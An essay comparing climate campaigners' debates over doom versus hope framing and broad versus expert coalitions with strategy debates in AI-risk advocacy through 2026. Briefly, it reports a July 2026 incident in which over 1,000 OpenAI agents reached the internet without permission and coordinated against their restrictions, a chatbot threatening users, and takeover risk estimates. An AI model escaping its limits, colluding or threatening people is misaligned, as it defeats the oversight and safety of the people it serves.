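# What climate advocacy's fights over doom and hope teach AI risk advocates

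## The two movements and the choices they share

Climate advocacy is the organised effort to persuade governments and the public to limit global warming, mostly by cutting greenhouse gas emissions from fossil fuels. It has been a mass political cause for almost forty years. Advocacy about advanced AI is a much newer public cause. Its main concern is existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Until 2023 most people who worried about this worked in AI labs, universities and think tanks, and they addressed officials and executives more than voters.

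AI campaigners look to the climate campaign because both movements ask people to accept costs now to limit a harm that lies partly in the future, and both face opposition from a rich industry. Some people have also worked in both. Transformer's late 2025 article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that Felix De Simone, organising director of the protest group PauseAI US, began in environmental policy.

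### Climate advocacy, 1988 to 2026

In June 1988 James Hansen, a climate scientist at the US space agency NASA, told a US Senate committee that the earth was warming and that he could tie the warming to the greenhouse effect with high confidence. Scientists had raised the problem for decades, but climate is usually said to have become a political issue in 1988. Later that year the United Nations set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the body of scientists that has reported to governments ever since.

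In 1997 governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, under which industrial countries promised to cut their emissions by about 5 percent from 1990 levels. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that spared developing countries, and the United States never ratified it. The next big American attempt, a bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits, passed the House of Representatives in 2009 and failed in the Senate in 2010. Nearly every country joined the looser Paris Agreement of 2015, which let each country set its own target.

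Protest grew quickly after that. In August 2018 fifteen-year-old Greta Thunberg began sitting outside the Swedish parliament on school days, and in September 2019 organisers counted several million people in one week of school strikes. In 2022 the US Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which paid for clean energy mostly through tax credits. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a spring 2023 essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, cited estimates of the act's eventual cost ranging from hundreds of billions of dollars to a trillion or more.

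The United States has since reversed much of this. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the country out of the Paris Agreement for a second time. In July he signed a tax law that ended many of the 2022 credits early. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency revoked its own 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for federal limits on those gases.

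### Public warning about AI, 2023 to 2026

The AI campaign went public less than four years ago with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published that March. The signatories, 31,810 by the institute's count, asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. No lab stopped. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, among the signatories.

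In 2025 the argument moved towards a general audience. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two longtime writers on AI risk, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached the New York Times bestseller list. A handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. A new statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence eventually gathered 134,015 signatures on the Future of Life Institute's site.

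The industry organised too. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with more than $100 million. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. That December, Trump signed an order seeking to limit state restrictions on AI, even as Fortune (2025) reported signs of a voter backlash in the previous month's local and state elections, much of it over the data centers that run AI.

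The political fights of 2026 were about both data centers and the fear of losing control of AI. In March Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to new data centers. Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presented the halt as a way to ensure "the safety of humanity". In June Alex Bores, a Democrat who ran on AI safety and became the top target of the industry-funded Leading the Future, lost a New York congressional primary by a few thousand votes. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out that this was not a clear victory for the industry's spending, because the winner had co-sponsored New York's AI safety law and supported a pause on data centers.

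By then the technology had advanced far beyond GPT-4. In December 2026 the strongest models work as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves or in large teams, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September, Brockman said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people at all kinds of tasks.

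Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on the same day that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had written rules. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, justified the bill by citing a July incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet without permission and worked together against their restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders and Casar had not yet introduced their bill in Congress. A Democrat and a Republican introduced a milder one that Thursday, and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, noted that its guidelines for AI agents would be voluntary.

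Within a week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading labs, with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Others had left labs with similar warnings. What was new, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, was that key staff still at the company backed the warning in public. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Tens of thousands of people then signed up to PauseAI's British branch in a matter of days, according to Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. (By the time the number reached that London newspaper it had become a 10 percent chance by the end of the decade, which is a much nearer deadline.)

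The November congressional elections went badly for the AI industry. Democrats took Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, partly credited anger over data centers, though that was a judgement made the morning after the vote. Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million, and most of their money in competitive races went to losers, but about two thirds of the total was crypto money, by the count in White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

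### The groups and what they want

Five organisations come up again and again in the arguments over strategy.

- PauseAI wants governments to stop companies from developing the next generation of AI models. Its first British protest, in 2023, consisted of two people outside Google DeepMind's London office. It forbids its members to break the law in its name.
- Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices.
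- ControlAI, a British nonprofit, also wants a ban on superintelligence. It lobbies politicians and pays popular video makers to explain the danger. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel drew about 8,000 over 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.
- Extinction Rebellion, which began in Britain in 2018 and made its name by blocking roads and bridges, wants governments to declare a climate emergency, cut emissions to net zero within a few years and let a citizens' assembly steer the policy.
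- The Sunrise Movement, an American organisation of young people, wants a Green New Deal, a programme of public spending that would replace fossil fuels and create jobs on the way.

Climate groups and AI groups have started turning up at the same events. Sunrise was a partner in a national walkout to "freeze AI" on 20 October 2026, according to the organiser's own page (Irreplaceable, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*). Several climate activists helped to found Irreplaceable, alongside civil rights and union leaders. Organisers staged the walkout in 50 US cities and campuses, but only about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's San Francisco office (KQED, *Freeze AI Now*, 2026). In London on 5 December, hundreds joined a march against AI. Murden (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, credited it to the campaign group Pull the Plug, and Mills (2026),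 in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, named Extinction Rebellion as a co-organiser. Pull the Plug's complaints are surveillance, misinformation, copyright and the environment. Its sign-up form, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, had a box for a climate bloc but did not mention extinction. PauseAI had held its own London march two weeks earlier. Mills put attendance at about 1,000, while the Turkish news agency Anadolu reported "hundreds" in *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*.

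### Words the arguments depend on

Framing is the choice of which side of an issue to emphasise. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 in 100 people survive an operation or that 10 in 100 die, and both frames give the same fact. Three frames matter here. Doom framing presents an issue mainly through its worst outcomes, such as collapse or human extinction. Hope framing presents it mainly through what people can still achieve and how. Present-harms framing presents it mainly through damage that people already see or fear in their own lives, such as lost jobs or harm to children. A single text can mix them. The 2023 pause letter warned of propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control of civilisation, and closed by promising "a long AI summer".

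Salience is how high people rank an issue among their concerns, regardless of which side they take. Nearly everyone in a town may want the library to open on Sundays, but hardly anyone will choose a mayor based on that.

Collective efficacy is the belief that people acting together can change the outcome. In a drought, a household that expects the whole street to save water will skip watering the lawn. If it expects to be the only one saving, it may well water anyway, however worried it is about the reservoir. The fight over doom and hope is largely about whether frightening people weakens this belief.

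A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders about what its supporters should think about an issue. For example, someone who has never thought about a proposed change to the sales tax might read a party's leaflet and vote the way the party recommends. Polarization happens when different parties' supporters move further apart on an issue. For example, two neighbours who vote for different parties might both mildly like bicycle lanes, but ten years later one campaigns for them and the other wants them removed.

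### Agreement, salience and law

A campaign can win people's agreement, make them care enough to act or vote on the issue, or get a law passed, and it can do any one of these without the others.

Agreement on AI is already broad but shallow. In a 2025 British survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found that 72 percent of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2023, but people can say that without having any opinion about superintelligence.

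Salience is harder to achieve, at least for extinction risk. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, after job losses and damage to human relationships. The ranking covers only AI concerns, so it doesn't show how AI compares with issues such as rents or hospital waiting times. Data centers, however, were clearly salient in 2026. *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026) described local opposition spreading across the country. In Wyoming a Republican won a House primary after running ads that promised to "stop data centers", and the Democrat who won Michigan's Senate primary had called for state and federal moratoriums, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). A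 voter may oppose a data center only because of electricity bills, so it's unclear how much of this opposition AI safety campaigners can count as support for their cause.

Governments can make law with little public pressure. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 and parts of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 owed a good deal to safety advocates working inside or close to government. Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay the act. Public campaigning doesn't guarantee that a law will last either. The Inflation Reduction Act had decades of climate campaigning behind it and still lost many of its tax credits within three years. Both movements need public support that outlasts changes of government, economic shocks and news events.

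### Two disputes

Campaigners disagree about how to get it, including whether to stress doom or hope. The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel argued in 2023 that AI campaigners should copy what worked for climate activists, "basically panic, lobbying, and outrage". *Second Thoughts* drew on the same climate history but concluded that doom drives people away and that campaigners should describe the problem as solvable.

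The other dispute is over whether to build a wide alliance or run a narrow expert campaign. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, thinks that technical people underrate the public and that different groups might unite if they met regularly and agreed on a common aim. The policy writer Anton Leicht expects a mass movement on AI to be taken over by people with crude or misguided proposals and to confuse the policy debate.

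An advocate's answer to one of these questions doesn't determine their answer to the other. *Second Thoughts* calls for a broad coalition and a hopeful message. Irreplaceable also has a broad coalition, which includes nurses and climate groups, but it tells them in its appeal that the people building AI say it could kill everyone. The 2023 extinction statement was just as grim, but its backers relied on the names of scientists and company heads for its authority.

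## Doom first or hope first: the two cases

Climate campaigners had argued over doom and hope for almost twenty years before AI campaigners took up the question. A climate communicator who read up on AI safety one summer wrote in *Notes from the other existential risk* that the form of the debates seemed familiar. Advocates of either approach want the public to know about the danger, and even those who lead with catastrophe nearly always propose a way to prevent it. They disagree about whether an audience should hear about the danger or the hope first and most often.

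The word "doomism" confuses things further. Michael Mann, a climate scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, uses it for the belief that the climate is a lost cause. Doom framing is a choice of emphasis, and someone can use it while believing that people can still prevent the worst. Mann tends to think that doom framing leads to doomism. His opponents reply that they never told anyone to give up.

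### The case for alarm

In July 2017 New York magazine ran "The Uninhabitable Earth", in which the journalist David Wallace-Wells described the worst that warming could do by the end of the century, including lethal heat, failed harvests and wars over resources. Readers opened it more than two million times within days, according to Margaret Klein Salamon (2017), who led a campaign called The Climate Mobilization. Science Feedback's *Scientists explain what New York Magazine article on “The Uninhabitable Earth” gets wrong* gave the article a credibility score of -0.7 on a scale from -2 to +2, based on reviews by scientists. Salamon acknowledged that it contained errors but thought it a largely accurate picture of the worst cases.

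Wallace-Wells (2019) argued for alarm in *Time to Panic* because people act on what they think is urgent and, in his view, Americans didn't think warming was. In a December 2018 survey, 73 percent of them said global warming was happening, the most since pollsters first asked in 2008. Yet in a poll a month earlier, most people would not pay even $10 a month to address it, and voters in Washington, a green state, had just turned down a modest carbon tax. He asked rhetorically whether those voters refused because they thought it was too late or because they didn't think the tax was necessary yet.

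A voter may also oppose the tax because they expect nobody else to pay or simply dislike it, and more fear won't necessarily change their mind. Still, probably few people in Washington voted no out of despair. Wallace-Wells concluded that complacency was a much bigger political problem than fatalism, and people who favor hope rarely estimate how many people have left politics out of despair.

Wallace-Wells also thinks that a softened warning leaves people with a false picture. For years journalists had named two degrees Celsius as the most warming the world could tolerate, and readers came to treat that as the worst that could happen. He thought it was closer to the best, because he put the most likely outcomes for 2100 between two and four degrees. (Projections have since come down to a little under three degrees on current policies.) He blamed what James Hansen, the NASA scientist who testified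 in 1988, had called "scientific reticence", in which researchers edit their findings so carefully that the danger sounds mild. A reply to Mann in Common Dreams (2017) made the same complaint, and added that scientists avoid gloom because they believe it paralyses people.

Wallace-Wells offers himself as evidence of how strong complacency is. He had spent three years reading climate research, including probably thousands of papers with bad news. When he pictured his daughter's life fifty years in the future, he still imagined a world much like the present one.

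If the world had started cutting emissions in 2000, cuts of about 2 percent a year would have kept warming safely under two degrees. By 2019 it needed about 5 percent a year, and another decade of delay would raise that to 9 percent. His last argument is that governments can hardly ask for cuts this large from people who think the problem is modest. In a television interview that Resilience quotes, Wallace-Wells said that nations had fought the Second World War "out of fear and alarm". The article adds that people consider remedies on that scale only once they acknowledge the full scope of the threat.

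His other examples come from campaigns that won. In 1962 Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, about the harm the pesticide DDT did to wildlife. Life magazine said she had overstated her case, and ten years later the US government banned DDT. Campaigners against drunk driving also used fear, not just praise for sobriety. Both campaigns could point to one particular thing to stop, so the hope side can fairly claim them as cases of fear with a remedy attached.

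Activists put the same case more bluntly. Extinction Rebellion's leading demand was "Tell the truth". Greta Thunberg told adults "I don't want your hope" and said she wanted them to panic and then act, though people who quote her often leave out the part about acting. Even people who agree that fear works disagree about which kind does. Grist's *It’s time for climate change communicators to listen to social science* credits Thunberg with starting an international protest movement by speaking of her own fear and future, but predicts that Wallace-Wells will win little new support outside the intelligentsia.

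Applied to AI, this reasoning leads to a larger demand. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that developers can't specify what goals a superintelligence will pursue, so it would almost certainly pursue goals that have no place for us. They argue that it would then beat humanity as a chess program beats a person, and that we can predict this result without predicting the moves. Even without hating anyone, it would take the resources that people live on. They therefore want governments to agree to halt the work. Concern about a smaller harm, such as biased hiring software, wouldn't lead anyone to propose a worldwide halt, so people who want one have to explain that they are trying to prevent extinction.

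They also have a tactical reason. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's website, they report that some officials in Washington, DC, share their concerns but can't solve the problem unless far more officials get involved. If each of those officials believes that hardly anyone else is worried, a campaign that keeps quiet about extinction leaves them all unable to make progress.

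Supporters of blunt warnings also point to SB 1047, a light-touch California bill of 2024 that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, submit to audits and be able to shut a model down. The leading AI companies fought it and the governor vetoed it. They argue that if the industry fights even mild proposals that hard, campaigners gain little by being mild. This argument looks weaker now that New York has an AI safety law.

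Hoel went furthest in *I am Bing, and I am evil*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective in February 2023, after Microsoft's new chatbot had threatened its users. He asked readers to imagine someone who was convinced of the dangers of climate change in 1970. That person could have listed every reason why nations would never cooperate, and would have been partly right, but Hoel thinks activism was still the correct move. He argued that plans could come later: "Right now, you don't need a plan. You just need to panic." Safety advocates had been politely asking companies to make sure there would still be humans in a couple of decades, which he thought was about as effective as politely asking Exxon to stop drilling.

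As evidence, Hoel says that collective action has already lowered the forecasts for warming, and that political will would have faded without some panic. He may be right, but he doesn't try to separate the effect of panic from the effects of cheaper solar panels and thirty years of negotiation.

### The case for hope

The modern argument against environmental gloom began with two American strategists, Michael Shellenberger and Ted Nordhaus. In *The Death of Environmentalism* (2004), they pointed out that Martin Luther King is famous for a speech about a dream, and asked how history would have gone if he had described a nightmare instead. At Harvard the next year, Shellenberger said that environmentalists had been giving the nightmare speech for forty years. Several people in the audience objected that the two men were belittling programmes that worked, such as habitat protection and river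 restoration, as Harvard Gazette (2005) reported. Richard Louv, a sympathetic newspaper columnist, concluded that warnings, shame and lawsuits all have a role, but a movement will fail if it has no attractive future to offer.

The share of Americans who told pollsters they believed in global warming fell from 71 percent in April 2008 to 56 percent in October 2009, soon after Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* had made the subject famous. *Apocalypse Fatigue* (2009), from the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank the two men founded, blames part of the fall on apocalyptic talk. It argues that as advocates grew louder and more alarmed, they drove away a conservative or moderate for every liberal they recruited.

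The evidence for this is thin. A financial crisis came between the two polls, and Nordhaus and Shellenberger themselves describe American opinion on warming as remarkably stable over two decades of good and bad economic times. The record 73 percent that Wallace-Wells cited came from a different survey, but pollsters recorded it at the end of 2018, the year he thought scientists had started to embrace alarm. Belief fell during one period of loud warnings and rose during another, so something other than the warnings must have affected belief in at least one of them.

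The Norwegian psychologist Per Espen Stoknes offers a mechanism. Chelsea Green's *Depressed about Climate Change?* quotes his list of five defences that people use against climate news. People treat the problem as distant, and they avoid messengers who bring doom or ask for sacrifice. They feel a conflict between what they know and how they live, which he calls dissonance. They use denial to get rid of fear and guilt, and they resist anything that sounds like criticism of their job or identity.

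Suppose a man driving to work hears on the radio that the earth is becoming a hothouse. He feels afraid and a little guilty, and nobody has told him anything he could do that would matter, so he turns off the radio to stop feeling this way. The next time he hears the warning it shocks him less, and eventually he decides that the people who keep repeating it are fanatics. In an interview with the journalist Irene Quaile (*Climate inaction*, 2019), Stoknes called this the doom barrier. He advised campaigners to talk about neighbours who have bought solar panels and to stress health benefits and lower risks at least three times as much as threats.

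In another interview, Yale Environment 360's *Can We Make People Care About Climate Change?*, Stoknes said that people in wealthy democracies had been more concerned about climate change 25 years earlier, before most of the evidence came in. His theory could explain the decline, but so could simpler explanations, such as the novelty wearing off. Thunberg is also a difficult case for him. He told Quaile that blaming the older generation makes it shoot back, but he also thought her school strikes might turn out to be a tipping point and that no communication expert would have come up with her.

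Mann makes a more political argument. He replied to the New York article in the Washington Post with Susan Joy Hassol, a climate communicator, and the cartoonist Tom Toles. They called doomist rhetoric in many ways as harmful as outright denial, because someone who thinks that nothing can stop warming has no more reason to cut emissions than someone who thinks it is a hoax. They wrote that fear does not motivate people, but worry, interest and hope do.

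They had factual objections too. Wallace-Wells had opened with a flood at a seed vault in Norway, and one of the vault's creators said there had really been no flood. Wallace-Wells had also exaggerated how soon frozen methane might escape, and he had misread a correction to one temperature dataset as a sign that the whole planet was warming twice as fast as scientists had thought.

By 2025 Mann saw doomism as a weapon. Mann and the vaccine scientist Peter Hotez (2025), in *Action on climate change faces new threat*, argued that polluters and oil states gain from it because it persuades some would-be activists that the cause is hopeless and turns the rest against mainstream scientists. Online doomers accuse Mann of selling "hopium", and Mann and Hotez believe that bots and trolls feed the quarrel. The geographer Mike Hulme (2021), in *The Manichean Mann*, had already criticised Mann for seeing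 the fossil fuel lobby behind everything, and counted 52 mentions of the Koch brothers, the oil and industrial magnates, in an earlier book by Mann. But Mann's main point doesn't depend on who runs the bots, because resignation can help polluters whether or not they encourage it.

Hannah Ritchie, a data scientist at Oxford, sorts attitudes to the future in Vox's *We need the right kind of climate optimism* by whether people expect it to be good or bad and whether they think anyone can change it. She finds optimists who think the future will take care of itself no more useful than pessimists who think it's fixed. She told RNZ (2024) that pessimists get an unearned reputation for wisdom, and that public argument has moved from denying global heating to saying it's too late to act.

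Some writers on AI safety have adopted almost all of Stoknes's reasoning. Films have shown murderous machines for decades, and the safety movement mostly adds more frightening images. In an international Pew Research Center survey in spring 2025, 34 percent of people were more concerned than excited about AI, and 16 percent were more excited than concerned. Campaigners who want positive visions conclude that the public has already heard the warning and now needs to hear what a good outcome would look like, such as earlier diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease or a personal tutor for every child. They think this would attract talented people to safety work, and that countries might cooperate more readily over a shared ambition than over a shared threat. Most of them don't ask for fewer warnings.

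Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that fear isn't enough to motivate people and that they also need an inspiring picture of what they are fighting for.

### Complacency, despair and false alarms

The usual complaint against hope is that it makes people complacent. Ritchie answers by distinguishing urgent optimism from complacent optimism. In an interview with Michael Svoboda, *A data scientist's case for 'cautious optimism' about climate change*, she explained that the title of her book, *Not the End of the World*, is closer to a vow that we will not let this be the end than to a reassurance. Wallace-Wells seems to have read it that way, because his endorsement on the publisher's page is one word, "Inspiring". But many more people see a title than read the book, and someone who sees only the title may well take it as reassurance.

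This complaint has more force with AI. An oil company that wants to delay climate policy gains nothing from a speech about a world without oil, whereas AI companies themselves promise a bright future with AI. When a safety campaigner describes the diseases that AI will cure, listeners have already heard it from the companies the campaigner wants to restrain. Positive visions could still help if they showed what careful development would protect, but so far most published examples are lists of benefits, which are equally good arguments for going faster.

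Critics of doom say it defeats itself by draining people's motivation to act. Hoel argues for panic, but he supplies some of the evidence for this complaint when he quotes a blogger whose fear of AI had left them unmotivated to work on anything, because it all felt pointless if death was ten years away. Hoel replies that the cure is activism, and that the movement doesn't need depression about the end of the world. Wallace-Wells gives the same answer in more detail. He sees politics as a way out of the private burden of climate fear, since one person's hamburgers hardly matter but a law on methane from cattle would. He thinks people should not have to manage their own carbon footprints before governments have seriously tried to legislate.

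Many AI protesters already combine fear with something to do. Michael Trazzi, who spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, told Transformer that the public already supports regulation and needs reminding that it has a voice. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, is encouraged by the campaign against the slave trade, which changed the public's mind quickly even though slavery was deeply embedded in the economy. Both men are trying to build what the hope camp calls collective efficacy.

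A warning about AI can also backfire in a way that a warning about carbon dioxide can't, because some people will want to own a machine powerful enough to end the world. In a comment on *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, a 2023 forum thread, a former climate activist accused AI safety people of starting the race they feared, and said the front-runners were all companies that talked about safety. He is partly right, since some of the leading labs had founders who were worried about AI. But he also says that ChatGPT brought in the billions, and ChatGPT was a product people could try for themselves rather than a warning. Hoel quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime, so evidently a person can believe the warning and build AI anyway.

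Failed predictions give critics a reason to dismiss later warnings. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, a 2026 attack on AI warnings, uses missed climate deadlines to argue that the same people are now raising false alarms about AI. Shariatmadari (2025) pointed out in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* that Yudkowsky is vulnerable to this kind of criticism because he once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari also wrote that a serial doom-monger can still be right. That is a good reason to examine the argument on its merits, but it doesn't help a campaigner much, because most voters will never do so and will go by the speaker's record.

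### What to say if you expect the worst

Each side thinks it is the honest one. In Harvard Gazette's *Forget 'doomers.' Warming can be stopped, top climate scientist says* (2024), Mann gives two reasons for opposing doomism, the first being that the science doesn't justify it. Wallace-Wells thinks the science does justify alarm and that cautious colleagues hid it. This disagreement is about facts, and anyone who thinks Mann has them right can be both hopeful and honest. The difficult case is the advocate who believes the worst is likely.

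In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares urges such people to state their real beliefs about AI "loudly and often", especially if they work in policy. He argues that listeners will treat extinction as embarrassing if the speaker does, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presents it as an obvious and serious threat. He suspects that many advocates confuse their own discomfort with the audience's. Some colleagues replied that confidence is good but that it's a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the listener doesn't find it so.

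The moral advice and the practical claim can be judged separately. If message tests showed that talk of extinction reduced support for every AI law, Soares would be wrong about persuasion but could still be right that citizens deserve to know why campaigners want what they want. The blogger Scott Alexander noticed in Astral Codex Ten that MIRI and its more moderate critics both speak sincerely, and that both, "coincidentally", think their own sincere message is also better public relations. Each side should find that suspicious. Advocates might ask whether they would change their favourite message if it tested badly, because if they would, they are relying on the persuasion argument.

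Hoel's advice rests on a message's effects rather than on honesty, although people often group it with Soares's. He writes that he isn't 100 percent confident in any of the thought experiments about superintelligence, accepts that activists will exaggerate, and welcomes outrage over chatbots' political opinions because it may bring oversight. An advocate who follows him chooses a message the same way as a campaigner who picks a cheerful slogan because it did well in a focus group.

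Campaigners can also mislead people without saying anything false. An engineer who thinks a bridge will probably collapse, but testifies only about its potholes, has told no lies, yet the council will vote only to resurface the road. AI campaigners run a similar risk when they talk about present harms to promote a cause that is really about extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on an eight-week fellowship for online creators, some of them former climate activists, that was part of a drive to convince the public that superintelligence could end civilisation. The creators had to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society, such as workplace automation. There's nothing wrong with that if they care about automation. A reasonable test is whether viewers would feel tricked if they later learned what the organisers feared most. The 80,000 Hours video team (*If anyone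 builds it, everyone dies*) had a milder version of this problem. While planning their third video about AI, they realised they had kept coming close to the extinction argument without ever making it.

Honesty also requires advocates to give their actual odds, and most are not as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* collects some estimates. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, puts the chance of losing control at over 90 percent if governments leave AI unregulated. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety lab, thinks an AI takeover is about 40 percent likely, and Jonas Vollmer puts the chance that AI kills us and runs the world itself at 20 percent. If Vollmer copied the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he would misreport his own view. He could honestly say that we'll probably be fine, but that a one in five chance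 of losing everything is intolerable. Advocates should also say what is uncertain. Lawfare's review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle, and perhaps can't: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether a hostile one would actually win, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

Pessimists about AI can often honestly offer good news too. Shlegeris, who puts the risk at 40 percent, says researchers now have a list of about 40 measures, none of which seems that hard, that could remove much of the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the disaster conditional on someone building superintelligence. A person can be almost certain that superintelligence would kill everyone and still be quite hopeful that governments will forbid it. A high estimate of the danger therefore doesn't commit anyone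 to a hopeless message, though a low estimate of the chance that any action works would. Advocates seldom say which of the two they are estimating.

That leaves the advocate who thinks that the danger is great and that the campaign will probably fail. Stoknes (2015), in *The Coming Climate Disruptions*, wrote for people in that position. He describes a passive hope that things will turn out well by themselves, and a heroic hope that we'll win if we try hard enough. Both depend on good odds, so they fail when the news is bad. People with stoic hope expect to weather whatever comes and do nothing to change it. Stoknes prefers what he calls grounded hope, which doesn't depend on a forecast. People act because it's in their character to act, and because nobody knows enough about the future to be certain that things will go badly. An advocate can honestly hold this attitude at any level of risk,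 but it is less useful for winning over the public, because it suits people who have already committed themselves and gives others little reason to start.

Hopeful campaigners also have a candour problem when they tie their hope to a target. In 2025 Mann and Hotez still wrote that rapid emissions cuts could keep warming below 1.5 degrees, and they criticised Hansen for calling that limit dead. They said he was confusing what governments would fail to do with what was physically impossible. That's a fair distinction for scientists to draw. But later that year the United Nations Environment Programme concluded that the world would very likely pass 1.5 degrees within a decade, and members of the public who had heard that the limit could still be met may not have noticed that nobody was promising it would be. Wallace-Wells had put the same hope more safely in 2019, when he wrote that the world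 had probably lost its chance to stay below two degrees but could still avoid three.

### Claims that evidence could test

No experiment can decide how much candour an advocate owes the public. Much of the rest of the dispute is about facts.

- **Fear makes people withdraw.** Mann and Stoknes say that it does, and Wallace-Wells says that too little fear is the commoner problem. Researchers can show people a frightening or a hopeful text at random and compare what they believe, which policies they support and how much effort they'll make. The psychologists who ran one such study in 63 countries wrote, in Scientific American's *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here’s How to Stimulate Climate Action*, that each camp was partly right, depending on the outcome.
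- **A remedy makes fear safe.** Hope-side writers mostly object to fear that comes without one, and Hoel says that the plan can wait. The test is to give two groups the same warning and add a concrete remedy for only one of them.
- **Hope breeds complacency.** Here the comparison is between people who read only about progress and people who read nothing, to see whether the first group becomes less willing to pay or to support new laws.
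- **Inactive people are complacent, or else resigned.** This needs only a survey that asks the same people how serious the problem is and whether anything can still be done.
- **Repeated warnings wear off.** Stoknes's doom barrier builds up over years, so a single reading in a laboratory can't confirm it or rule it out. It would take studies that return to the same people many times.
- **Talk of extinction costs the speaker credibility.** Soares thinks that confident speakers will find listeners receptive, and the moderates fear that they'll lose the room. Message tests can compare extinction with job losses or harm to children, and should measure trust in the speaker as well as support for a ban.
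- **Alarm drives the other party away.** Nordhaus and Shellenberger blamed the tone of the warnings for polarization. To check this, researchers have to separate the effect of tone from that of party cues, since politicians were changing their positions in the same years.
- **Failed predictions destroy trust.** Polls from before and after a well-known deadline passed could show whether the public noticed, and whether it held the failure against the whole cause or only against the person who set the date.

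## Wide alliance or narrow expert campaign: the two cases

Campaigners who have settled on a message still have to decide who should deliver it and how many other causes to join. Climate advocates ended up with a wide alliance after decades. AI safety began as a field of specialists, and its members disagree about whether it should stay one. Those who want a wide alliance often fear extinction as much as those who want a narrow campaign, but they think most of the public will only come to the subject through something that already bothers them.

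### The case for a wide alliance

AI companies have far more money than AI safety groups, and that money buys access to government. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a mid-2026 essay by a technology founder who is new to the field, reports that AI companies and their allies held over 530 ministerial-level meetings in Britain and outnumbered everyone else by 8.7 to 1. It also cites a study of nearly 1,800 US policy questions, which found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy. The essay argues that this describes politics when few voters are watching. Once a question comes up at town meetings and decides elections, a politician may have more to lose from angry voters than from an unhappy donor.

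The fight over data centers supports the case for a wide alliance. By the essay's count, more than 800 local groups in 49 states were organising against them, and in 2025 community opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction. No campaign about superintelligence has disrupted the industry on that scale.

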